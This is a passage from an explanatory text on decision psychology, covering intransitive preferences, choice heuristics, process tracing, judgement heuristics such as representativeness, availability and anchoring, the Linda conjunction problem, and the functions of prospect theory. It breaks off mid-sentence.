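The lexicographic rule lets even a tiny difference decide. Ignoring small differences avoids this, but it can make preferences circular, which breaks the transitivity axiom. Suppose the tenant treats rents less than £50 apart as equal and then takes the larger flat. The options are a small flat at £900, a medium one at £930 and a large one at £960. The tenant prefers the medium flat to the small one and the large flat to the medium one, since each costs only £30 more. But the large flat costs £60 more than the small one, so the tenant prefers the small flat to the large one.

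Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce such circles. Gamble *a* gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble from *b* to *e* raised the previous one's chance by 1 in 24 and cut its prize by 25 cents, so *e* gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for *a* to $1.83 for *e*. Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, so that people would find neighbouring chances hard to tell apart.

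Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing *a* and *e*. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student picked *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but picked *a* over *e* only 15 per cent of the time. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a circle, and the pattern was statistically reliable in five by Tversky's test. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

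In a second experiment, Tversky screened 36 students and asked 15 of them to choose between pairs of university applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced a circle, compared with the 20 per cent he calculated for people with transitive preferences who sometimes choose inconsistently. When Tversky showed one student the circles, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but thought the rule behind them was reasonable.

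People can also choose in circles without ignoring anything. Suppose someone compares two options one attribute at a time and prefers *x* to *y* when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big[u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big] > 0$$

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the value of *x* on attribute *i*, and the function φᵢ determines how much a difference of a given size counts. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, such a person's preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every φᵢ is a straight line, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. If large differences count for more than that, the preferences can be circular even though the person considers every attribute.

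### Were the circles real?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate their objection about preferences held at different times with a student who repeatedly asks an academic adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so the preferences are consistent on any one day even though the choices from all three days combined form a cycle.

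They proposed a test that allows for such changes. If a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, though perhaps a different one each time, then for any three options

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

where *P*ₓᵧ is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*. The reason is that whenever the person ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, they must also rank *x* above *z*. The student described above chose *a* over *c* 70 per cent of the time and *c* over *e* 60 per cent, so they should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30 per cent of the time. They did so only 15 per cent of the time. But with 20 choices per pair, a gap of this size can easily arise by chance, and the test gave no good evidence against transitivity for this student. It gave such evidence for only one of Tversky's eight.

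Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 students without screening them first. Each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in an updated version of Tversky's gambles and in two new sets. One student clearly failed the test, and did so in both sets with cash prizes. Nobody failed it when the prizes were goods such as coffees and film rentals.

A person can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Someone whose preferences run in a circle, in one direction half the time and in the other the rest, would choose each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time and pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data too. In a comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) questioned their assumption that people draw a ranking afresh for each choice. But his own results don't support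 Tversky's conclusion either. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists his experiments with Roman Gutierrez and with Jeffrey Bahra among the attempts to replicate Tversky's study that found few people behaving as a lexicographic semiorder predicts.

Later statistical work has given Tversky more support. In 2014 Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, who co-wrote the 2011 critique, used Bayesian methods and found strong evidence against the changing-rankings model for three of Tversky's eight students. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his data and four replications, comparing a version of the semiorder with a version of the rule that adds up differences. For two-thirds of the participants whose choices the models could predict, the best model predicted circular majorities. For about a fifth of all participants, adding up differences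 explained the choices better than ignoring small ones. Some people do seem to choose in circles when given gambles that make this likely, but a circle alone is weak evidence that they used a simple rule.

### Watching the search

Psychologists can infer a person's rule from their choices only when the rules lead to different choices, as with the four flats. Since about 1970 they have also used process tracing, which records what people look at and in what order. Suppose the sixteen scores are on face-down cards, and the tenant turns them over one at a time. A tenant using weighted adding turns over all sixteen, usually one flat at a time. A tenant using the lexicographic rule turns over the four rents and stops. A tenant using elimination by aspects goes down one column after another, checking fewer flats each time. A tenant using the conjunctive rule with standards of 5 works along each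 row until a score falls below 5 or the row ends, turning over two cards for flat A, one for B, two for C and four for D.

The American psychologist John Payne combined such a board with recordings of people thinking aloud. In his 1976 study, people chose among 2, 6 or 12 flats described by 4, 8 or 12 attributes. With two flats, they generally looked up the same amount of information about each and weighed one against the other. With six or twelve, they rejected some flats after checking only one or two attributes and looked more closely at those that remained. The same people therefore moved from compensatory to noncompensatory rules as the number of flats grew, and often used both within one choice.

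*The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, reports that other research has found the same tendency, though mostly among shoppers.

Search records cannot always show which rule a person used. People using weighted adding look at the same cards in the same order as people using equal weights, so only the choice of flat A or flat B can show which of the two rules they used. A person who goes down the columns may be eliminating flats, or may be using a compensatory rule that adds up the differences between them. Thinking aloud can help, since people say things like "too expensive", but it may also change how they decide. The evidence is therefore best when the search, the choice and the time taken all fit the same rule.

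### Effort and accuracy

Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson tried to explain why people switch between rules. In a 1988 article and their 1993 book *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, they broke each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a number, adding, multiplying, comparing two numbers or discarding an option. They measured a rule's effort by counting the steps it takes.

For the four flats, weighted adding requires reading 20 numbers, then 16 multiplications, 12 additions and 3 comparisons, or 51 steps. The equal-weights rule takes 31. The lexicographic rule takes 14, half of them to find the most important attribute. Some steps are harder than others. When the researchers trained people to follow particular rules and timed them, a multiplication took a little over two seconds and an addition less than one. Dropping the weights removes all 16 multiplications, so it saves a larger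 share of the time than of the steps.

They measured accuracy by comparing a rule with both perfect and random choice:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{V_{\text{rule}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

*V* is the chosen option's value as calculated by weighted adding, so the best choice scores 1 and random choice scores 0 on average. The four flats are worth 60.5 on average, and the best is worth 70. The equal-weights rule picks a flat worth 61 and scores 0.05. The lexicographic rule picks one worth 57 and scores −0.37, which is worse than the average for random choice.

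But these flats were chosen to make the rules disagree, and shortcuts usually do much better. Payne and his colleagues simulated thousands of choices among gambles whose prizes had the same set of probabilities, which served as weights. When the probabilities were similar, the equal-weight rule achieved about 90 per cent of the possible accuracy with roughly half the effort of weighted adding. When one prize was much more likely than the rest, the lexicographic rule did about as well with about 40 per cent of the effort. No shortcut did well in every case, and the lexicographic rule suits problems with "one very important dimension" (lecture slides, *Heuristic Choice Models*).

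The simulations also suggested that people should stop trying to weigh everything when time is short. When the number of steps was tightly limited, several heuristics were more accurate than weighted adding that was cut off partway. A tenant who runs out of time after carefully scoring flats A and B knows nothing about C and D, but could have learned something about all four by checking just the rents.

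In the experiments, people chose among gambles by opening boxes on a computer screen. When one prize was much more likely than the others, they concentrated on it and compared the gambles on one attribute at a time. With 25 seconds for each choice, they mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also shifted from examining one gamble at a time towards examining one attribute at a time. These changes broadly matched the efficient strategies in the simulations, and the people who adapted most also chose more efficiently.

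This is good evidence that people adapt, but it doesn't explain how they know which rule to use, and calculating the best rule each time would lead to Conlisk's regress. Payne and his colleagues thought that people learn from experience which rules work, and notice simple cues such as a long list or a deadline. If so, people don't need to calculate the trade-off, but they may use a poor rule when a problem is unfamiliar.

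### The priority heuristic

Most of these rules were designed for flats and products. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed that people also choose between gambles by considering one reason at a time, without multiplying prizes by probabilities. For two gambles that each have two possible gains, the steps are:

1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, take the gamble with the higher one.
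2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

People supposedly round the tenth in the first step to a convenient number, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. For losses, the order is the same, but people look for the smaller loss, or the higher chance of it. For gambles with more than two outcomes, the chance of the best outcome is a fourth reason.

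The heuristic can explain why most people prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The smallest gain in both gambles is nothing, and the chances of getting nothing, 80 and 75 per cent, are too close to decide the choice, so people should go for the larger prize. When the choice is between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 and 3,000 for certain, the smallest gains are nothing and 3,000. That difference is well above the threshold of 500 (a tenth of the largest prize, rounded from 400), so people should take the certain 3,000, as 80 per cent of people did. The heuristic also predicts the choices in Allais's problems and, because it ignores small differences, the circular preferences Tversky found.

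Brandstätter and colleagues tested the priority heuristic on choices from earlier studies, counting how often it predicted the majority choice. They compared it with cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, using parameter values estimated from other sets of problems.

| Set of problems | Priority heuristic | Cumulative prospect theory, average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 simple gambles | 100% | 64% |
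| 90 pairs of five-outcome gambles | 87% | 73% |
| 56 choices between a gamble and a sure amount | 89% | 79% |

This is impressive for a rule that has no adjustable settings and ignores all the middle outcomes in a five-outcome gamble. But the comparison depends partly on the settings used for prospect theory, which with one set of estimates also predicted 87 per cent of the five-outcome choices. Brandstätter and colleagues had also based the order of the reasons on earlier findings about how people choose, including findings from the kind of gambles they were explaining.

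Majority choices can also hide how individuals choose. A problem on which 51 per cent of people choose what the heuristic predicts counts as much as one on which 95 per cent do. Regenwetter and colleagues pointed out that a group's majority choices could match the heuristic perfectly even if nobody in the group used it.

Birnbaum tested individual choices more directly. Suppose two changes to a gamble are each too small to change a person's choice. If the person considers one reason at a time and ignores small differences, making both changes together shouldn't change the choice either. In his experiments, many people switched when he made both changes, as they would if they were combining the reasons. His 2008 tests of prospect theory also included problems in which most people chose the opposite of what the priority heuristic predicts.

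In 2008, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen tested whether people look up information in the way the priority heuristic predicts. Someone following the heuristic should compare the two gambles' smallest gains, then compare the probabilities. Someone weighing prizes by their chances should look back and forth between each prize and its probability. When the researchers hid the numbers behind boxes on a screen, people made far more of these moves within a gamble than the heuristic predicts. Such moves don't prove that people multiply prizes by probabilities, since anyone has to read the two together to understand a gamble. But they are hard to reconcile with a rule that mostly compares across gambles.

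Brandstätter and colleagues had some process evidence of their own, since people in their 2006 experiment decided faster when the heuristic needed one reason than when it needed three. In their 2008 reply, they agreed that it fails on some sets of problems, but argued that every strategy works well on some problems and badly on others. They meant theirs for difficult choices, between gambles of similar average value, and had said in 2006 that it didn't apply when one gamble dominates the other or when the averages are "strikingly different". Without this restriction, it would predict that people take a certain £11 over an even chance of £100.

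The restriction is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that people avoid trade-offs. To know whether the heuristic applies, people have to compare the average values at least roughly, and those averages combine prizes with probabilities. The heuristic still summarizes many majority choices compactly, but the evidence from individuals and their searches makes it doubtful that most people follow its steps.

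### Learning and changing rules

Experiments on learning give some support to Payne's idea that experience teaches people which rule to use. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked people to judge repeatedly which of two companies was more creditworthy, and told them after each judgement whether they were right. Many began by combining the information. They kept doing so when the task rewarded it, but more people came to rely on the single best clue when the task rewarded that instead. However, these tasks had right answers, whereas someone who chooses a flat seldom finds out how happy another one would have made them.

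People are slower to give up a rule that used to work than to learn it in the first place. In 2006, Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had people choose among shares in a simulated stock market. Participants adapted well to the first market, but when the experimenters changed which strategy paid best, many kept their old one even though it now cost them money. The rule a person uses may therefore depend as much on past problems as on the current one.

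Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied choices outside the laboratory in *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations for Conversational AI*, using 955 Korean conversations about where to travel or what to eat. They labelled the remarks with the language model GPT-4, after adjusting its instructions until its labels agreed with human coders' labels on small samples. In 42 per cent of the conversations people settled for something good enough, and in 16 per cent they looked for the best option. The rest were mixed or unclear.

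Among the 3,416 remarks that showed a heuristic, 46 per cent referred to feelings about an option, 18 per cent to the most important attribute and 10 per cent to one outstanding feature. People set several minimum standards in only 2.4 per cent of the remarks and eliminated options attribute by attribute in 1.6 per cent.

People rarely eliminated options aloud, but they did so almost seven times as often in conversations that reached a decision as in those that didn't. For heuristics in general, the ratio was about two and a half. The figure for elimination comes from only about 55 remarks, and people may start ruling options out because they are already close to deciding. They may also eliminate options silently, since telling a friend that their favourite restaurant is too expensive can seem rude.

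## How do people judge what is likely?

Someone deciding whether to join a start-up can't look up its chance of going bankrupt and has to estimate it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make such estimates with a few heuristics, and described three: representativeness, availability, and adjustment from an anchor. They thought these shortcuts were generally useful but sometimes led to "severe and systematic errors".

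### Working backwards from mistakes

Nobody can observe how another person estimates a probability, so Tversky and Kahneman studied the errors in people's estimates. They compared this to studying eyesight. People judge the distance of a mountain partly by how sharply they see it, which usually works because distant objects look hazier. But the mountain looks closer than it is on a very clear day and further away in mist. Researchers can infer from these errors that people rely on sharpness, which they couldn't infer from accurate judgements because many other cues would produce those too.

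To find a judgement heuristic this way, a researcher first guesses what people might be using in place of probability, such as how easily examples come to mind. The researcher then finds a case where this substitute would give the wrong answer, and predicts the direction of the error. The method requires a standard of correctness. Sometimes this is a fact, such as the number of English words that begin with K. But nobody knows the true probability that a particular stranger is an engineer, so researchers can only check whether people's estimates fit together as probability theory requires. Most of the disputes are about questions that can only be checked in this second way.

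### Representativeness

People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is to belong to a group by how closely it resembles the group. If they hear about a shy, tidy man who loves detail, they think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, even though there are far more farmers than librarians. The share of people who belong to a group, its base rate, has no effect on resemblance, so the heuristic predicts that people will neglect base rates.

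Tversky and Kahneman tested this with short personality descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For each description, they estimated the probability that the person was an engineer. If *E* stands for engineer, *L* for lawyer and *D* for the description, Bayes's rule gives the odds as

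$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(L\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid L)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(L)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers, and it is the same for everyone. The second is 70/30 for some participants and 30/70 for the others, so the odds should differ by a factor of (70/30)², or 5.44. If people who thought there were 30 engineers put the chance at 50 per cent, the others should have put it at about 84 per cent. In Kahneman and Tversky's original 1973 report, the averages were 50 and 55 per cent.

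Participants understood the base rates. When they had no description of a person, one group put the chance that he was an engineer at 70 per cent and the other at 30 per cent, matching the share of engineers each group had been given. But when they read about Dick, a capable and well-liked married man of 30, both groups said 50 per cent, although nothing in the description suggested either engineering or law.

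People who judge by resemblance also ignore the size of a sample. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Fifty-three students said the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because the share of boys varies more by chance in small samples.

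Later experiments found that people do use base rates to some extent. People give a base rate more weight when they read it after the description, when it changes from one question to the next, or when the experimenter encourages them to think like statisticians. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them. Experience doesn't always correct this error. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the right answer each time. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when people later estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

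### Availability

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, since common things are usually easier to remember. But it can lead to errors when something other than frequency makes examples memorable, as when a driver who has just passed an overturned car overestimates the risk of an accident.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, people judge whether a word in an English text is more likely to start with K or to have K as its third letter. It is easier to think of words by their first letter, so people can be expected to say that K is more common at the start. In the original experiment, published in 1973, 152 people compared the two positions for K, L, N, R and V, all of which appear more often in third place. Of the 152, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate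 was that a letter appeared in first place twice as often as in third.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve of the 20 consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, so someone who assumes that consonants usually come first will be right more often than not, but wrong about all five of these. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters. They found that people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, and that how easily people recalled the words did not predict their estimates well.

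*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test that is better because it measured recall as well as estimates. In 60 seconds, students asked for seven-letter words ending in "-ing" listed 6.4 on average, while those asked for seven-letter words with N in sixth place listed 2.9. Other students estimated how many such words they would find in four pages of a novel. The median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" words and 4.7 for words with N in sixth place. But every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has N in sixth place, so there can't be fewer words with N in sixth place than "-ing" words.

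### Adjustment and anchoring

People often estimate a quantity by starting from some number, the anchor, and adjusting it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people usually adjust too little, so a higher anchor should produce a higher estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than this number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people whose number was 10 and 45 for people whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the number's effect on their estimates.

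People can also supply their own anchors. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from that result.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also makes plans look safer than they are. A plan with seven steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, has only a 48 per cent chance of succeeding, assuming the steps are independent. Someone who starts from 90 per cent and adjusts too little will be overconfident. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people chose a bet that required seven successes in a row at those odds over a bet with a 50 per cent chance.

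Adjustment may not explain why the wheel affected people's estimates. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later argued that when people consider whether a number supplied by someone else could be correct, they think of facts that fit it, and these facts then influence their estimate.

### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick proposed that many heuristics work by attribute substitution. When people have to judge something difficult, such as the probability that Dick is an engineer, they judge something easier instead, such as how much he sounds like one, and use that as their answer, usually without noticing the switch.

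Kahneman and Frederick distinguish two families of mental operations. System 1 is fast and works by association, while System 2 is slower and can follow rules. System 1 supplies the easy answer, and an error results if System 2 doesn't correct it. This account predicts that people will substitute a related quantity for the required one when only the related one comes readily to mind and they have no obvious reason to reject it. Kahneman relied heavily on this account in an article based on his Nobel lecture.

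To test for substitution, researchers ask one group the hard question and another group the easy one, then compare the answers. Kahneman and Tversky had already done this in 1973. One group ranked fields of study by how likely a student called Tom W. was to be studying them, and another ranked them by how much he resembled a typical student in each. The two rankings were nearly identical.

The theory covers representativeness and availability but not anchoring, since people in the wheel experiment answer the question they were asked. Kahneman and Frederick suggested replacing anchoring as the third heuristic on the list with the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how they feel about it.

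### Linda

The best-known problem in this research is about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear protests. Participants judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Most people choose the second, which is impossible under the rules of probability. Imagine 100 women who fit the description, of whom five are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers are all among those five, so there can't be six of them. In general, if *T* means that Linda is a bank teller and *F* that she is a feminist, then

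$$P(T \text{ and } F) = P(T) \times P(F \mid T) \le P(T)$$

because *P*(*F* | *T*), the probability that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, can't be more than 1. This is true however likely it is that Linda is a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy.

They found it in many versions of the problem:

| Version | Number of people | Ranked "feminist bank teller" higher |
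|---|---|---|
| Ranking eight statements, students without statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Ranking eight statements, doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
| Choosing between the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rating "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against "feminist bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choosing which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
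| Rating both statements, graduate students with statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Resemblance explains the pattern well. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students to rank the eight statements by how well Linda fitted each one, the average rankings correlated at 0.98 with those for probability. When they removed the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

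People may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked a similar possibility with doctors, who ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom and an unusual one together as more likely than the unusual one alone. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had understood each symptom as one the patient would have, not the only one.

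Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't show how often people make them in daily life. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that significantly fewer people broke the conjunction rule when they could earn a little money for answering correctly.

### What does "probable" mean?

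Gigerenzer rejected the word "fallacy". In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he objected that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible", and that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, not to whether one woman is a bank teller. People also expect a questioner to tell them only what is relevant. Nobody would need Linda's description to answer a question about mathematical probability, so people reasonably assume the question is about something else.

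In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked 18 students in Munich to solve the problem and then explain what "probability" meant in it to someone who didn't know the word. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical explanation. Only seven of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical.

They then described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 people broke the rule in one study, and three of 23 did in another. When people were instead asked for the probability that one of the 200 women, picked at random, was a bank teller, 16 of 24 broke it. Across earlier and new studies, the median rate of violations was 87 per cent when people ranked probabilities and 17 per cent when they estimated frequencies.

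Tversky and Kahneman had themselves discovered the effect of frequencies. In a 1983 problem about heart attacks, 65 per cent of people broke the rule when estimating percentages, but only 25 per cent did when estimating numbers out of 100 men. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of another. They also had evidence that the word "probable" didn't fully explain the error. In another experiment, people bet on which sequence of colours would appear in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. With real money at stake, 65 per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, though the longer sequence contains the shorter one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that the wording of this problem was ambiguous in other ways.

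If frequencies help only by making the comparison easy, they shouldn't help people who see just one of the two questions. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1996 by asking people to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". Among students who estimated both numbers, 64 per cent obeyed the rule. But when separate groups estimated each number, the median was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for bank tellers who were also active feminists. The difference suggests that people estimate frequencies by resemblance too, although, as Gigerenzer pointed out, nobody in these groups contradicted themselves.

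Hertwig then questioned how people interpret the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are friends. In 1997 he repeated the experiment with 30 people in each group. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

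### Testing the dispute together

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter through joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman describe three experiments. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. For feminist bank tellers, Hertwig proposed wording that included "bank tellers and are", which he thought nobody would take to mean everyone in either group. The experiments also differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high-school teachers, people had to judge.

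| Average estimate out of 100 | One other category | No other category | Five others, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction was right when people also judged other categories, and Hertwig's was right when they didn't. Kahneman suggested that comparing categories encourages people to think in terms of resemblance, and that they reason more analytically about a single category. A similar problem about James, a rebellious young man who might be a Republican and an artist, produced no effect in the first experiment. The two sides still disagreed, but the experiments made it hard to argue that wording or resemblance alone explained everything.

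In 2004 Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson checked how people understood "and" in problems of this type. Most took it to mean that both things were true, and most of those people still made the error.

### Which effects have held up?

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the joint experiment with 1,032 people and no other categories. This time the Linda description produced the effect with both phrases. The average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 with "and" and 19.6 with "and are". These differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. The James description again produced no effect, with estimates of 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republicans who were also artists. So resemblance can distort frequency estimates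 even when the wording is clear, but not for every description.

Anchoring has done better in replications. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Four of its tests concerned anchoring, with questions such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. All four effects were larger than one standard deviation, and larger than in the original study. But these anchors were also hints, because participants learned that the distance was more than 1,500 miles or less than 6,000, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune gives no information. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tested whether random numbers would change the prices people put on goods and found only very weak effects, though pricing goods is a different task from estimating distances.

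Many Labs also included a test related to representativeness. People imagined seeing a gambler roll three dice and estimated how many times he had already rolled. They gave higher estimates when the imagined roll was three sixes than when it was two sixes and a three, although the result of one roll gives no information about how many came before it. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations. The project didn't test the letters problem or the engineers and lawyers problem, so the evidence on those comes from smaller studies.

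### Are the labels too vague?

Gigerenzer made a broader complaint, comparing the names of the three heuristics to "Rorschach inkblots", in which researchers can see whatever they like. Once a result is known, one of the three will almost always fit it. If people give base rates too little weight, a researcher can attribute this to representativeness, and if they give them too much, the researcher can say that they anchored on the base rate and adjusted too little.

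Kahneman and Tversky answered that they didn't need to define representativeness in advance, because they could measure it by asking people. This is a good answer where they did measure it. One group ranked how well Linda fitted each statement and another ranked how probable each statement was, so the two rankings could have disagreed. The same goes for the number of "-ing" words students could list. But measuring resemblance doesn't show when people will rely on it, or how much weight they will give to a base rate they also know. Nobody predicted from the heuristic that Linda would produce the effect and James would not. Substitution doesn't remove the difficulty either, unless the researcher specifies beforehand which easier question people will answer.

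Later theorists wrote down equations. Support theory is one example, though it leaves open where the support for each description comes from. Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2016) defined how representative a trait *t* is of a group *G* as

$$\frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid \text{not } G)}$$

or how much more common the trait is inside the group than outside it. This develops an idea from the 1983 paper. Tversky and Kahneman had found that most people thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, though most people in another group knew that more actresses voted Democratic. If 2 per cent of actresses and 0.1 per cent of other women have divorced that often, the ratio is 20. If 70 per cent of actresses and 50 per cent of other women vote Democratic, it is only 1.4. Since anyone with the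 population figures can calculate these ratios, the definition can turn out to be wrong, which is what Gigerenzer was asking for.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2014) explained many of the same errors without resemblance. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting, but misread each case with some small probability *d*. If the true share is *p*, the average estimate is

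$$d + (1-2d)\,p$$

If *d*, the chance of misreading a case, is 10 per cent, true shares of 5 per cent for bank tellers and 4 per cent for feminist bank tellers produce average estimates of 14 and 13.2 per cent. These are close enough that random error will often reverse their order. But random error alone can't reverse it more than half the time, and in the original Linda problem more than eight people in ten judged "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller". To explain that, Costello and Watts have to assume that people misread cases more often when judging two things at once.

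For anchoring, Falk Lieder and colleagues (2018) proposed that people adjust in small steps and stop when the extra accuracy from another step isn't worth the time. The anchor should then have more influence when time is more valuable, and less when mistakes are more serious. They found both effects in their experiments. This seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment made no difference in the wheel experiment. In 2010, Joseph Simmons and colleagues had suggested that people who want to be accurate adjust further only if they are sure which direction to go. Few people know whether 10 or 65 per cent is too high or too low for the proportion of United Nations members that are African.

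## How well do models built on this research predict choices?

Researchers need a formula to predict which gamble people will take, because knowing that people simplify choices isn't enough. The most influential formula comes from prospect theory. Once a person has edited a gamble into gains and losses, the theory assigns it a number much as expected utility does, but uses the value of each gain or loss instead of the utility of each outcome, and decision weights instead of probabilities.

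### The value and weighting functions

For a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the formula is

$$V = w(p)\,v(x)$$

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used these forms for the two functions:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

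"Advances in Prospect Theory" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports a median estimate of 0.88 for α, the exponent applied to a gain to calculate its subjective value, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. The median for λ, the measure of loss aversion, was 2.25, so losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100.

The median for γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.055, an even chance gets 0.42 and a 99 per cent chance gets 0.91. Raising a chance from 99 per cent to certainty adds about ten times as much weight as raising it from 10 to 11 per cent. In a gamble with an even chance of $200 or $100, the $200 gets a weight of 0.42 and the $100 gets the remaining 0.58.

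These settings come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The point at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure amount showed what the gamble was worth to them. The medians for gambles on $100 were:

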